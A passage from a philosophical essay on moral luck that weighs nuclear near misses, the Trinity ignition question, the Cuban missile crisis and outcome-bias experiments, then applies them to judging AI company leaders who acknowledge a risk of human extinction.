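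Real near misses are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how often such a failure would have ended in disaster. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, thinks luck is the better explanation for such escapes, though she observes that people who trust nuclear deterrence usually take them as proof that the system fails safe, because somebody stays calm or a technical safeguard works. The Goldsboro bombs probably should have exploded, she writes, and a different officer would probably have reported the missiles as real. Petrov himself said it was lucky he was on shift that night.

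Which of these readings is right depends on whether whatever prevented the disaster would prevent it again. A safety device that has passed thousands of tests probably would, but an officer's scepticism is much less reliable if most of his colleagues would have followed the rules. Governments also keep many near misses secret, so historians probably count too few. Psychologists have found that people don't always learn the right lesson from the near misses they do hear about.

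### Lucky, mistaken or careful

People can survive a dangerous-looking project in very different ways. Consider three civilizations that each launched one.

- The lucky civilization faced a real 10% chance of extinction, and chance spared it, like the survivors in the paired case.
- The mistaken civilization was never in danger. Its scientists' best evidence put the risk at 10%, but they had misunderstood the physics, and the project could not have killed anyone.
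- The careful civilization started with a project that carried a 10% risk. Its leaders paid for two years of safety work, and launched only when they had good evidence that the danger was gone.

A civilization's survival is weak evidence of which of these three kinds it is. If its historians think all three equally likely beforehand, the probability that luck spared it falls only from 33% to 31% when everyone lives. To find out which kind it is, they would have to examine the project itself.

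The lucky and the mistaken leaders are equally blameworthy under the control principle, because both accepted what they believed was a 10% chance of killing everyone and they differed only in physical facts that neither knew. In Rowe's example, Beth fires what she thinks is a live round at Adam, and the fact that it is a blank doesn't make her a better person. Even someone who believes in outcome luck has little reason to blame one group of leaders more than the other, because neither killed anybody. The lucky leaders did put people in more real danger, and one could hold that this makes their act worse, but the mistaken leaders deserve no credit for the difference.

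The careful leaders deserve credit for not gambling, but this depends on what they knew when they launched. If they had launched before learning whether the safety work had succeeded, they would have been taking whatever risk remained on their evidence, even if the work turned out to be perfect. They would also deserve no credit if an engineer had secretly installed the safeguard against their orders.

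### The Trinity test

In July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, tested the first one in the New Mexico desert. Three years earlier the physicist Edward Teller had wondered whether such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The worry, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) describe it in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, was that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse with one another or with hydrogen from water vapour. If the reactions released energy faster than the air lost it, the fire would spread around the world.

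J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project. Hans Bethe, who later headed the laboratory's theory division, thought the trip unnecessary. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes him as saying in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". He had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

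The fullest surviving analysis is a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the test. Konopinski and Teller also seem to have written one in 1943, and the scientists' reasoning before the test was probably similar. The 1946 report compares the energy fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. When the authors were unsure of a number, they chose the most dangerous value. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they met with enough energy.

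Even on these assumptions, the reaction would always lose more energy than it gained. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the statement that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". The safety margin narrowed at extremely high temperatures, which only bombs much bigger than any then planned could produce. Even with a bomb of more than a thousand cubic metres, the hot electrons would lose further energy to light, which would stop the reaction.

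The report ends less confidently. It could not rule out a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way. It called further work on the subject "highly desirable" because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

A much-quoted figure for the risk comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. He reportedly said that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, and that he had approved the test after calculations showed the odds were low enough. Many accounts give these odds as three in a million, but Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives them as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth as large. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the expected number of deaths would be about 7,000 on the first version and under 800 on the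 second. Bethe rejected the three-in-a-million figure in print, and Inside Science reports that he called ignition impossible. It is not clear that anyone ever calculated such a probability. The safety margin in the 1946 report is a ratio of energies and does not directly measure the odds.

Any figure that small would also have to allow for mistakes in the physics. If there was one chance in a thousand that the calculation contained a serious error, and one in a thousand that the air would ignite if there was one, that possibility alone would add a risk of one in a million. Los Alamos did make serious errors. In 1954 its Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because the designers had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients.

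The question came up again in 1946, when the navy was preparing to test atomic bombs at sea. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, worried that an underwater explosion might ignite the ocean, and thought the argument for running even the slightest risk of that was very weak. Bethe (1946), writing for the public, called the concern about air and water "very well taken" and set out to examine it. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at another American weapons laboratory, concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear explosion under any circumstances. The oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they have, and even then igniting them would take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

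Luck did not save the world in July 1945. We know this because physicists worked out whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The world's survival of the Trinity test is almost worthless as evidence, since everyone should have expected it even if the chance of ignition had been three in a million.

To judge the scientists, we need to know what they reasonably believed before the Trinity test. Bethe had checked the calculations and was convinced that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. If his confidence was justified, he was not gambling with extinction. He had taken an alarming idea seriously enough to find out what was wrong with it, which is much of what we would want from a careful scientist.

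Compton is harder to excuse if he really believed the odds in Buck's article. He was then like the mistaken leaders, though at far smaller odds, and the 1979 result can't excuse him. His comparison with Nazi slavery also no longer applied, because Germany had surrendered two months before the test. The war with Japan may still have been reason enough to run such a tiny risk. But the people at risk had no say in it, and according to Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), there is no evidence that the scientists raised the question with civilian leaders. Compton might deserve some blame for that, but far less than leaders who accept a 10% risk in order to get rich.

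### October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. After several days in which war seemed close, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

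Kennedy later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that the odds of war had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, afterwards thought the risk of nuclear war might have been as high as one in a hundred. Both estimates were of the risk of war, not extinction. A nuclear war in 1962 might have killed hundreds of millions of people, but it would probably have left many alive to study it, so the anthropic shadow is weaker here than for a disaster that kills everyone.

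The two estimates are close to the 30% and 1% figures for the five crises. The peaceful ending does little to show which estimate was more accurate, and the near misses are more informative. Someone who initially thought 30% and 1% equally likely should still give the higher figure a probability of 41% after one survived crisis.

The most famous close call of the Cuban missile crisis happened on 27 October 1962, when American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The submarine was hot, short of power and out of contact with Moscow, and the Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on B-59, helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other members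 of the crew disputed parts of this story, so nobody can be sure how close the captain came to firing. Weiner adds that Kennedy and his advisers threatened the Soviet leaders without understanding that nuclear weapons in Cuba were already usable.

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy to bomb the missile sites in Cuba, wrote in 1969 that the president had succeeded through "plain dumb luck". Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, has argued that scholars and officials give too little weight to luck when they explain why nuclear crises ended peacefully. He thinks this has made them overconfident that leaders can control the next one.

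On the opposing view, the crisis ended peacefully because leaders on both sides feared nuclear war and acted to avoid it. Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike, and both he and Khrushchev made politically painful concessions. According to Nye, the fright also made war less likely in the following year. The American government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review went further and credited deterrence with a significant fall in deaths from war. Weiner objects that this assumes the way leaders practised deterrence prevented war.

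Caution and luck can both help explain why war did not start. Fear of war is a good explanation for why neither leader chose to start one, but it does much less to explain why an event unknown to both of them did not set one off. Deterrence theory also leaves room for luck. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat of nuclear war can be credible partly because nobody fully controls whether war happens. A government that relies on such a threat can hardly claim that it kept the danger in check through skill alone.

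Arkhipov's restraint was his own choice. But Kennedy did not choose Arkhipov or know that he was there, so Kennedy was lucky that somebody on B-59 argued for calm.

If Kennedy thought at the time that the chance of war was at least one in three, he needed an exceptionally good reason to take that risk. He was facing a hostile government that had deceived him about the missiles, which is a better excuse than a desire for wealth. But his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, doubted that the missiles changed the military balance much, so the benefit may not have been nearly enough to justify the risk. The peaceful ending doesn't weaken that criticism. Kennedy's best defence is that he acted to lower the risk by rejecting the air strike that many of his advisers wanted and by giving Khrushchev a way to retreat.

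People are less to blame for dangers they could not reasonably have known about. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans told Moscow that they would use small explosive charges to signal submarines to surface, but the message apparently never reached the Soviet submarine B-59. Whether the Americans were negligent depends partly on whether they should have foreseen that a submarine might carry a nuclear torpedo, and the answer would be the same if the captain had fired it.

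Khrushchev has less excuse than Kennedy. He began the crisis by secretly sending the missiles, and unlike Kennedy, he knew that Soviet forces around Cuba had nuclear weapons they could use in a battle. He deserves credit for backing down, but he is still to blame for putting everyone in danger. Neither leader deserves credit for what Arkhipov did.

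## How people judge gamblers who escape harm

Historians disagree about how much credit Kennedy deserves for the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis, and nobody can rerun the crisis to find out. For smaller decisions, psychologists can approximate a rerun by describing the same choice twice, changing only the outcome, and comparing how people rate the choice.

### The same decision with a different ending

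Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate the thinking behind medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. The students knew the same odds as the physician. They gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

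Each student saw both versions of every case, spaced well apart. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two the same in the rest. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results ought to count. Seven said no, though they had favoured the successful decisions, and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated successes higher on average.

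This is outcome bias, which means rating a decision by its result even when you know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. It differs from hindsight bias, which means thinking, once you know something happened, that it was more likely or foreseeable than it seemed beforehand. Baron and Hershey stated the odds to separate the two biases. They also thought it sensible to judge by results when you don't know what the decision-maker knew, since a bad result is then some evidence of a bad decision.

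In another experiment, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Forty people rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. Gambling received an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, although they knew that the equivalent of a fair roulette wheel had decided the outcome. They also rated taking the $200 higher if the man learned that the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3). A government that refused to risk extinction might likewise look foolish if people later discovered that the project would have worked.

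Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Psychologists often report such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, they call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gap was 1.10 by this measure when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did.

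Only 44 participants said results should not count, and they too rated successes higher (*d* = 0.64, though the figure is uncertain because the group was so small). Most of the others said results should count, with an average answer above 4 on a five-point scale, whereas nearly all the students questioned in 1988 said the opposite. Some may have taken "the outcome" to include the possible outcomes and their odds. Otherwise, most of these people were following a standard they accepted, and a critic who calls their ratings biased has to show that the standard is wrong.

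Neither team included a group that wasn't told the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. If only failure changes ratings, a generation that survives a gamble would judge its leaders much as people did before the launch, but if success also raises ratings, the leaders would gain approval from a chance event.

### One story or two

These experiments were about the quality of decisions, and people might judge blame differently. In experiments reported in 2008, the psychologist Fiery Cushman used stories that separately varied whether a character wanted to cause harm, expected to, and did. Whether she caused harm strongly affected how much blame and punishment people thought she deserved, but had little effect on whether they called her act wrong. Cushman suggested that people have two ways of making moral judgments, one based mainly on the person's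 state of mind and one based also on the harm she caused. If so, survivors could agree that their leaders' launch was as wrong as the one that killed everyone, and still blame their leaders less.

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), noticed that most experiments of this kind had shown each person only one ending. Philosophers who discuss moral luck compare two people who differ only in their luck, so Kneer and Machery showed some participants one ending and others both. Their main story resembles Nagel's baby-in-the-bath example. Anna tells her two-year-old son to stand beside the tub while she answers the phone, and comes back five minutes later to find him drowned. Beth does the same, but finds her son still standing where she left him.

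In one experiment, 196 people read about either Anna or Beth, and in another, 95 people read about both. The table shows how much the ending affected their judgments, and how many of those who read both stories judged the two mothers alike.

| Judgment | *d*, one story each | *d*, both stories | Judged the mothers alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
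| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

A second story, about toymakers who use untested paint that may contain lead, gave similar results. Of 320 people who read both endings, 83% found the two toymakers equally blameworthy, but only 55% would have punished them equally. Judgments of blame were therefore closer to judgments of wrongness, whereas Cushman had found them closer to judgments of punishment. Cushman suggested to Kneer and Machery that the wording might explain the difference, since he had asked about "blame" and they had asked who was "blameworthy".

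Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of moral luck may hardly exist. It arises only if most people both believe the control principle and judge the unlucky more harshly, and few people judge the unlucky more harshly when they compare the two cases directly. The paired case is also a direct comparison, so if these results carry over to it, most people who consider the two civilizations together will find their leaders equally to blame, though many may still want to punish them differently.

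One weakness is that Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy each mother was "for leaving her son alone". Someone could answer that Anna and Beth were equally to blame for that, and also blame Anna for a death. This would fit Zimmerman's view that luck affects only the scope of blame, and even a believer in outcome luck might answer the same way. But they also asked a more general question about two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind, when only chance makes one of them cause something very bad. Again 83% agreed that both were equally blameworthy, so the wording probably doesn't explain most of the result.

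People who see both stories may also give matching answers partly to look consistent. All of these participants were recruited online, mostly or entirely in the United States, and Kneer and Machery say the results should be tested in other cultures. Still, philosophers can no longer assume that ordinary people who have compared the cases share the harsher verdict.

### How likely it looks afterwards

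If most people reject moral luck when they think about it, why are those who read only one story harsher on Anna? Kneer and Machery asked 566 people how likely an accident had been. Those who read about Anna said 59% on average, and those who read about Beth said 47%. Those who read about Anna were also more convinced that she should have realised how dangerous it was, and this explained much of their harsher judgment. They did not think she had known more about the danger.

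Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2022), found the same pattern in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In their story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. Among 169 people who each read one version, those who read about the flood thought a flood had been more likely and the farmer more negligent. The ending had a fairly large effect on blame (*d* = 0.70) and a very large one on punishment (1.18). Among 84 people who read both versions, the effects fell to 0.49 and 0.63, and most people blamed the two farmers equally.

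The distortion shrank a little when Kneer and Skoczeń had people estimate the odds before hearing the ending, or imagine a different ending. It shrank most when an expert in the story gave the actual probability. In the paired case everyone accepts the 10% figure, so hindsight should have less influence there than in ordinary life. The outcome might still affect people's judgments, though, as it did when Baron and Hershey stated the odds.

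False beliefs may also explain part of the harsher verdict. Nautilus' *How considering false histories changes our moral judgments* describes 2010 experiments in which Liane Young and her colleagues used a similar bath story. They pointed out that unlucky people in such stories usually believe, wrongly, that no harm will come, so others may blame them partly for that false belief. Kneer and Machery found no sign of this in their own data. The leaders in the paired case believed only that there was a 10% risk, which was true in both civilizations, so if Young's account is right, people would have one less reason to blame the unlucky leaders more.

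Punishment is different, because the result matters to people even after they account for negligence. Nobes (2023) found that people who caused accidents usually received heavy punishment only if they had been negligent and the result was bad. *They should have known better* reports the same pattern in experiments about a driver. If that pattern held for gambles with extinction, leaders who killed nobody would face little punishment, even from people who thought them reckless.

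### What near misses teach

In a 2008 study, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped safety checks to save time. In one version, the spacecraft developed a fault but kept working because of the way it happened to be facing the sun. People who read this version, some of whom worked for NASA, thought almost as well of the manager as people who read that nothing had gone wrong. People who read that the same fault had destroyed the mission thought worse of him.

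Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who knew about earlier lucky escapes took more risks, for example by driving a Mars rover through a storm. They argued that the escapes made the danger feel smaller, even to people who hadn't changed their estimate of its probability.

Near misses can also make people careful. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin published experiments about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that had not happened, but more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened. Details of the event can affect which way they see it. People are reassured when a hurricane leaves their house untouched, but if it drops a tree on the neighbour's empty car, they notice that someone could have been sitting there.

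The missile crisis of 1962 frightened leaders in the second way, and Nye thinks it made war less likely the following year. The survivors in the paired case may have nothing comparable to frighten them, because the chance event doesn't occur and there is no alarm or damage to investigate. They would remember the launch as a success, although another launch would be just as dangerous.

### Whether the findings discredit outcome-based blame

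People who believe in equal blame can use these experiments against their opponents. Moore's argument from guilt, for example, is weaker if people feel guiltier after causing harm largely because they overestimate how likely it was. Kneer and Machery call the harsher verdict a performance error and compare it to misreading a grammatical sentence such as "The old man the boat", which sounds wrong until you see that "man" is the verb.

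But people who rate an accident as more likely after it has happened are not necessarily making a mistake. Brian Hedden argued in *Hindsight bias is not a bias* (2019) that someone who is unsure what the evidence supported can reasonably use the outcome to help work it out. The bath story gives no odds, so suppose a reader thinks the chance of an accident was either 36% or 70%, and considers the two equally likely. By Bayes's theorem, she should put the chance at 58% if the boy drowns and at 47% if he doesn't. Those are almost exactly the averages that Kneer and Machery found.

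The comparisons don't show that this reader is wrong, either. If she reads both stories and sees that Anna and Beth were in identical situations, she should give both the same odds. The difference between her estimates would then disappear, as it largely did in the experiments, whether or not she had been biased before. So Kneer and Skoczeń are too quick to treat its disappearance as evidence of bias. Baron and Hershey have better evidence because they stated the odds, but they asked about the quality of decisions, not blame. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the study that started this research, Fischhoff asked people to judge how likely past events had been and found that they overestimated what they would have known without being told the result. Psychologists are still working out the causes. For example, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues returned to the idea that the bias comes from how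 people update their knowledge in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (2025).

Hedden's argument doesn't excuse the harsher verdict in the paired case, though, because there everyone knows the odds.

A minority of people still judge unlucky gamblers more harshly after comparing the cases, and the experiments give no reason to think that all of them have misjudged the odds. They may believe, as Moore does, that harm adds to what an offender deserves. They could be right even if 87% of the public disagrees, but they can no longer easily claim to be defending common sense about blame.

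Another defence is that outcome-based blame helps people learn, much as Adam Smith thought that dread of causing harm makes people careful. Justin Martin and Cushman argued in 2015 that a habit of punishing people for accidental harm could have evolved for this reason. Others can't easily see how careful someone was, but they can see the harm, and someone punished for it has a strong reason to take more care. Victor Kumar used such findings in 2018 to defend moral luck, mainly in relation to punishment.

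This is a good reason to punish careless drivers who hurt people, because there are many drivers and they make many journeys. It shows less about what any of them deserves. But outcome-based blame teaches the wrong lesson about risking extinction, because only people who survive the gamble can learn from it. To teach leaders not to take that risk, people would have to blame them for gambles that humanity survived.

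### How survivors will probably judge their leaders

Survivors see only one outcome, like the people who read only about Beth, so the experiments suggest they will be more lenient than someone comparing the two civilizations. They will probably rate the decision more highly than they would have after a disaster, think the risk was smaller, and see little need for punishment. They may also give their leaders too much credit. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, people held the decision-maker more responsible for a successful operation than for a fatal one.

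Survivors may still blame their leaders. Beth's son was unharmed, but people who read only about her rated the wrongness of her behaviour at 5.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.0 for Anna's. If people judge leaders in the same way, many survivors will say that the launch was seriously wrong, but they may be reluctant to do anything about it.

The experiments are a less reliable guide to how survivors will treat their own leaders. Participants read about strangers and had nothing to gain, whereas the survivors have grown rich. Aiyer and colleagues mention 1998 research in which good results improved people's view of their own group but bad results did not damage it, so loyalty might make survivors more lenient. But the leaders came close to killing the people who are judging them, and anger about that might outweigh both loyalty and gratitude.

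Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how people judge leaders who gamble with extinction and survive. The experiments described here involved a few deaths at most. The closest work is on how bad people think extinction would be. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber reported surveys of about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Most did not think that extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors, although more did when the researchers prompted them to consider the distant future. Many people who survived a gamble with extinction might therefore think about the eight billion who could have died and overlook everyone who would never have been born.

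Survivors can partly correct for having seen only one ending. Kneer and Machery asked 140 people to imagine two endings to the same toymaker's story, and the great majority blamed him equally in both. A historian could likewise describe the launch as it happened and then as it would have gone if the chance event had occurred. Judging by Kneer and Skoczeń's results, she would help her readers more by printing the scientists' 10% estimate and the date the leaders accepted it.

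## Judging AI developers before the outcome is known

Some of the people building advanced AI think it could end humanity, and nobody knows yet whether it will. To judge them now, we need to know what they believe about the risk and what reasons they have for taking it.

A developer accused of recklessness can deny being aware of the risk, claim that running it was right (a justification), or admit that it was wrong but deny deserving full blame (an excuse). The same words often serve as either a justification or an excuse. "Somebody else would have done it" can mean that the act made nothing worse, which is a justification, or that it was too much to expect anyone to refrain, which is an excuse.

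### What the developers have said

The heads of the largest AI companies can't easily claim they didn't know about the risk. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), quotes this remark and one by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

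In 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". That year Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of Claude, put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Both men signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for reducing that risk to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Häggström concludes that ignorance of the danger cannot explain their conduct.

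They have not withdrawn these warnings. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, repeats Amodei's range, gives Elon Musk's estimate as about 20%, and quotes Altman as saying in September 2026 that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". In his latest statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei gives no figure. He writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them very small.

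Some of their staff are more worried. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article in Czech, describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares it to a coin toss. The interviewers admit that they chose people through their own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented.

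These figures are much less reliable than the 10% in the paired case. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". But recklessness doesn't require a precise figure. A hunter who fires at something moving in the bushes can't defend himself by saying he didn't know whether the chance that it was a person was 5% or 30%.

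The scope of the guesses matters more. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Amodei's range covered any catastrophe on the scale of civilization, so his figure for extinction may be lower. The estimates also usually cover the combined risk from all developers. The leaders in the paired case were responsible for the whole 10% risk, but the head of one AI company is responsible only for the risk that company adds.

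Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some of these executives don't fully believe what they say. They argue that people who seriously expected their work to kill their friends would show some horror and try desperately to prevent it. That may be true of some executives, but it would be a poor defence. Someone can know that a gun may be loaded without feeling afraid of it. And an executive who gave a high figure only to sound important would have misled everyone who relied on it.

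### People who think the risk is negligible

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he sees a bigger danger in a few companies controlling AI and, through it, most of what people read and hear. He has called AI doom a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

If LeCun believes that the systems he builds pose no serious risk, he isn't reckless, however advanced they are, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. If his belief is reasonable, nobody would blame him for failing to see a danger that the evidence didn't support. He can cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control of AI. If his belief is unreasonable, he might be negligent, like a driver who never checks his brakes.

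It is hard to say how confident a reasonable sceptic can be. In a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 1,489 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18%. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the result on television as about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", but the question also covered loss of power without extinction. Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted replied, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply.

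A sceptic who gives the survey's median only a one-in-ten chance of being about right, and assumes there is otherwise no risk, is still left with a 1% risk. If half of that is a risk of extinction, the expected toll is 40 million deaths. The sceptic can fairly answer that a thousand guesses are no better than one if none of the guessers has good evidence, but this objection applies equally to anyone who is sure that the risk is close to zero.

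Other developers can't use LeCun's defence, even if he turns out to be right. In that case AI was never going to kill everyone, but a company whose leaders believed there was a 15% risk would resemble the mistaken civilization, which misunderstood the physics of its project. Two companies that release almost identical systems on the same day could deserve different amounts of blame if only one company's head thought the release might be a disaster.

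### "Somebody else would build it"

Musk once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In June 2025, after starting his own AI company, he said he had realised that AI would happen whether or not he took part. He could "either be a spectator or a participant", he said, and he preferred to participate. Häggström finds the same idea in Altman's 2019 remark that technology happens because it is possible.

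The argument that the race is inevitable justifies joining it only if one more competitor makes no difference. That is doubtful, because each new company competes for customers and researchers and gives the others a reason to hurry. The argument also depends on everyone else continuing. If five companies each go ahead because the other four will, each may be right about the other four, but together they have created the race they all describe as inevitable.

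Irving thinks companies exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem, and says they could stop on their own. If one company stopped, the total risk might not fall by much, since rivals would take over some of the work. But the company would no longer be contributing to the risk, and other people's willingness to do something wrong is rarely a reason to do it yourself. For example, a chemist who refuses to make poison for a murderer has done the right thing, even if the murderer finds another chemist.

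The argument is a little stronger as an excuse. People under heavy pressure deserve less blame for giving in to it, and an executive who slows down alone may lose investors, staff and perhaps the company. But those are losses of money and position. Courts don't excuse a factory owner for skipping safety checks just because his competitors skip them, and he endangers far fewer people. Häggström suggests several explanations for the developers' behaviour, including competition and confidence in their own abilities, but points out that an explanation is not automatically an excuse.

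Many AI researchers justify building something so dangerous by saying that China would otherwise build it first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no one gave this reason when OpenAI began. They also think that someone who dreaded both the danger and China building it first would at least have proposed an international treaty. This criticism is now less fair to Amodei, who called in September 2026 for the United States to seek coordination with China, although he also wants to keep restricting China's supply of advanced chips.

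### A careful company in the lead

Amodei's main defence is that his company, Anthropic, makes the whole industry safer. He describes a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to compete for staff, customers and good publicity. He tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices.

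Setting an example for other companies would justify Anthropic's existence if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than the extra competition raised it. Suppose that without Anthropic the other companies would together run a 15% risk of extinction. If Anthropic's example lowers that by three percentage points and the extra competition raises it by two, then its existence saves 80 million lives on average. If the two numbers are swapped, it causes 80 million deaths on average. Nobody has measured either effect, and most of the people who judge that Anthropic lowers the risk overall would have to close the company if it didn't.

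Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, though he says it also gives a company more influence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safer practices. He thinks that is a bad bargain if even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can set an example without being in first place.

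The history of these companies is another reason for doubt. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the good of humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. As Häggström tells it, the belief that more responsible people should be in charge has helped create four competitors.

Some evidence supports Amodei, though. When Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

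Even if Anthropic's existence lowers the total risk, that would not justify everything it does. A company that needs to stay near the front to have influence may not need to release each model as early as it does. Employees can also ask whether their own jobs lower the risk. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. That seems the right test, provided he asks what would change his mind. His colleague Mary Phuong advises people to be suspicious of what she says, because their company pays her.

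### What the benefits are worth

The leaders in the paired case wanted money they could have had five years later. Amodei hopes for much more, including cures for people who are ill now, for whom five years is a long time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

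The benefits of AI can justify the risk only if going more slowly would lose too many of them, and Amodei's own figures suggest it would not. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. By the earlier calculation, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1.5 percentage points, even if AI would otherwise have saved everyone who died in the meantime. Suppose the risk of something going seriously wrong is 10%, the bottom of his old range, and the delay would halve it. The risk of extinction would then fall by five points if every such catastrophe killed everyone, and by slightly more than 1.5 if only one in three did.

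This comparison depends on a guess about how much a delay would help. Someone who thought a delay would help very little, and that AI would prevent every death, could reasonably oppose it. But someone who thinks the risk is at least 10% and that more time would greatly reduce it can't cite the sick as a reason to hurry. Amodei now accepts that development should slow down.

The people at risk have also not agreed to the gamble. In *Are you anti-technology?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares support letting customers who understand the dangers risk their own lives on a mad invention. They even think London was right to industrialise, although the coal smoke made bystanders ill. They object to risking the whole human species, especially when the odds are so poor.

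Some people in the industry have said that human extinction might not be so bad if AI replaced us. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, has asked whether it would be so terrible if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "specieist" for taking humanity's side. Anyone who risks extinction for that reason has a worse defence than other developers, because he can't say he was trying to avoid extinction.

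### Whether precautions are enough

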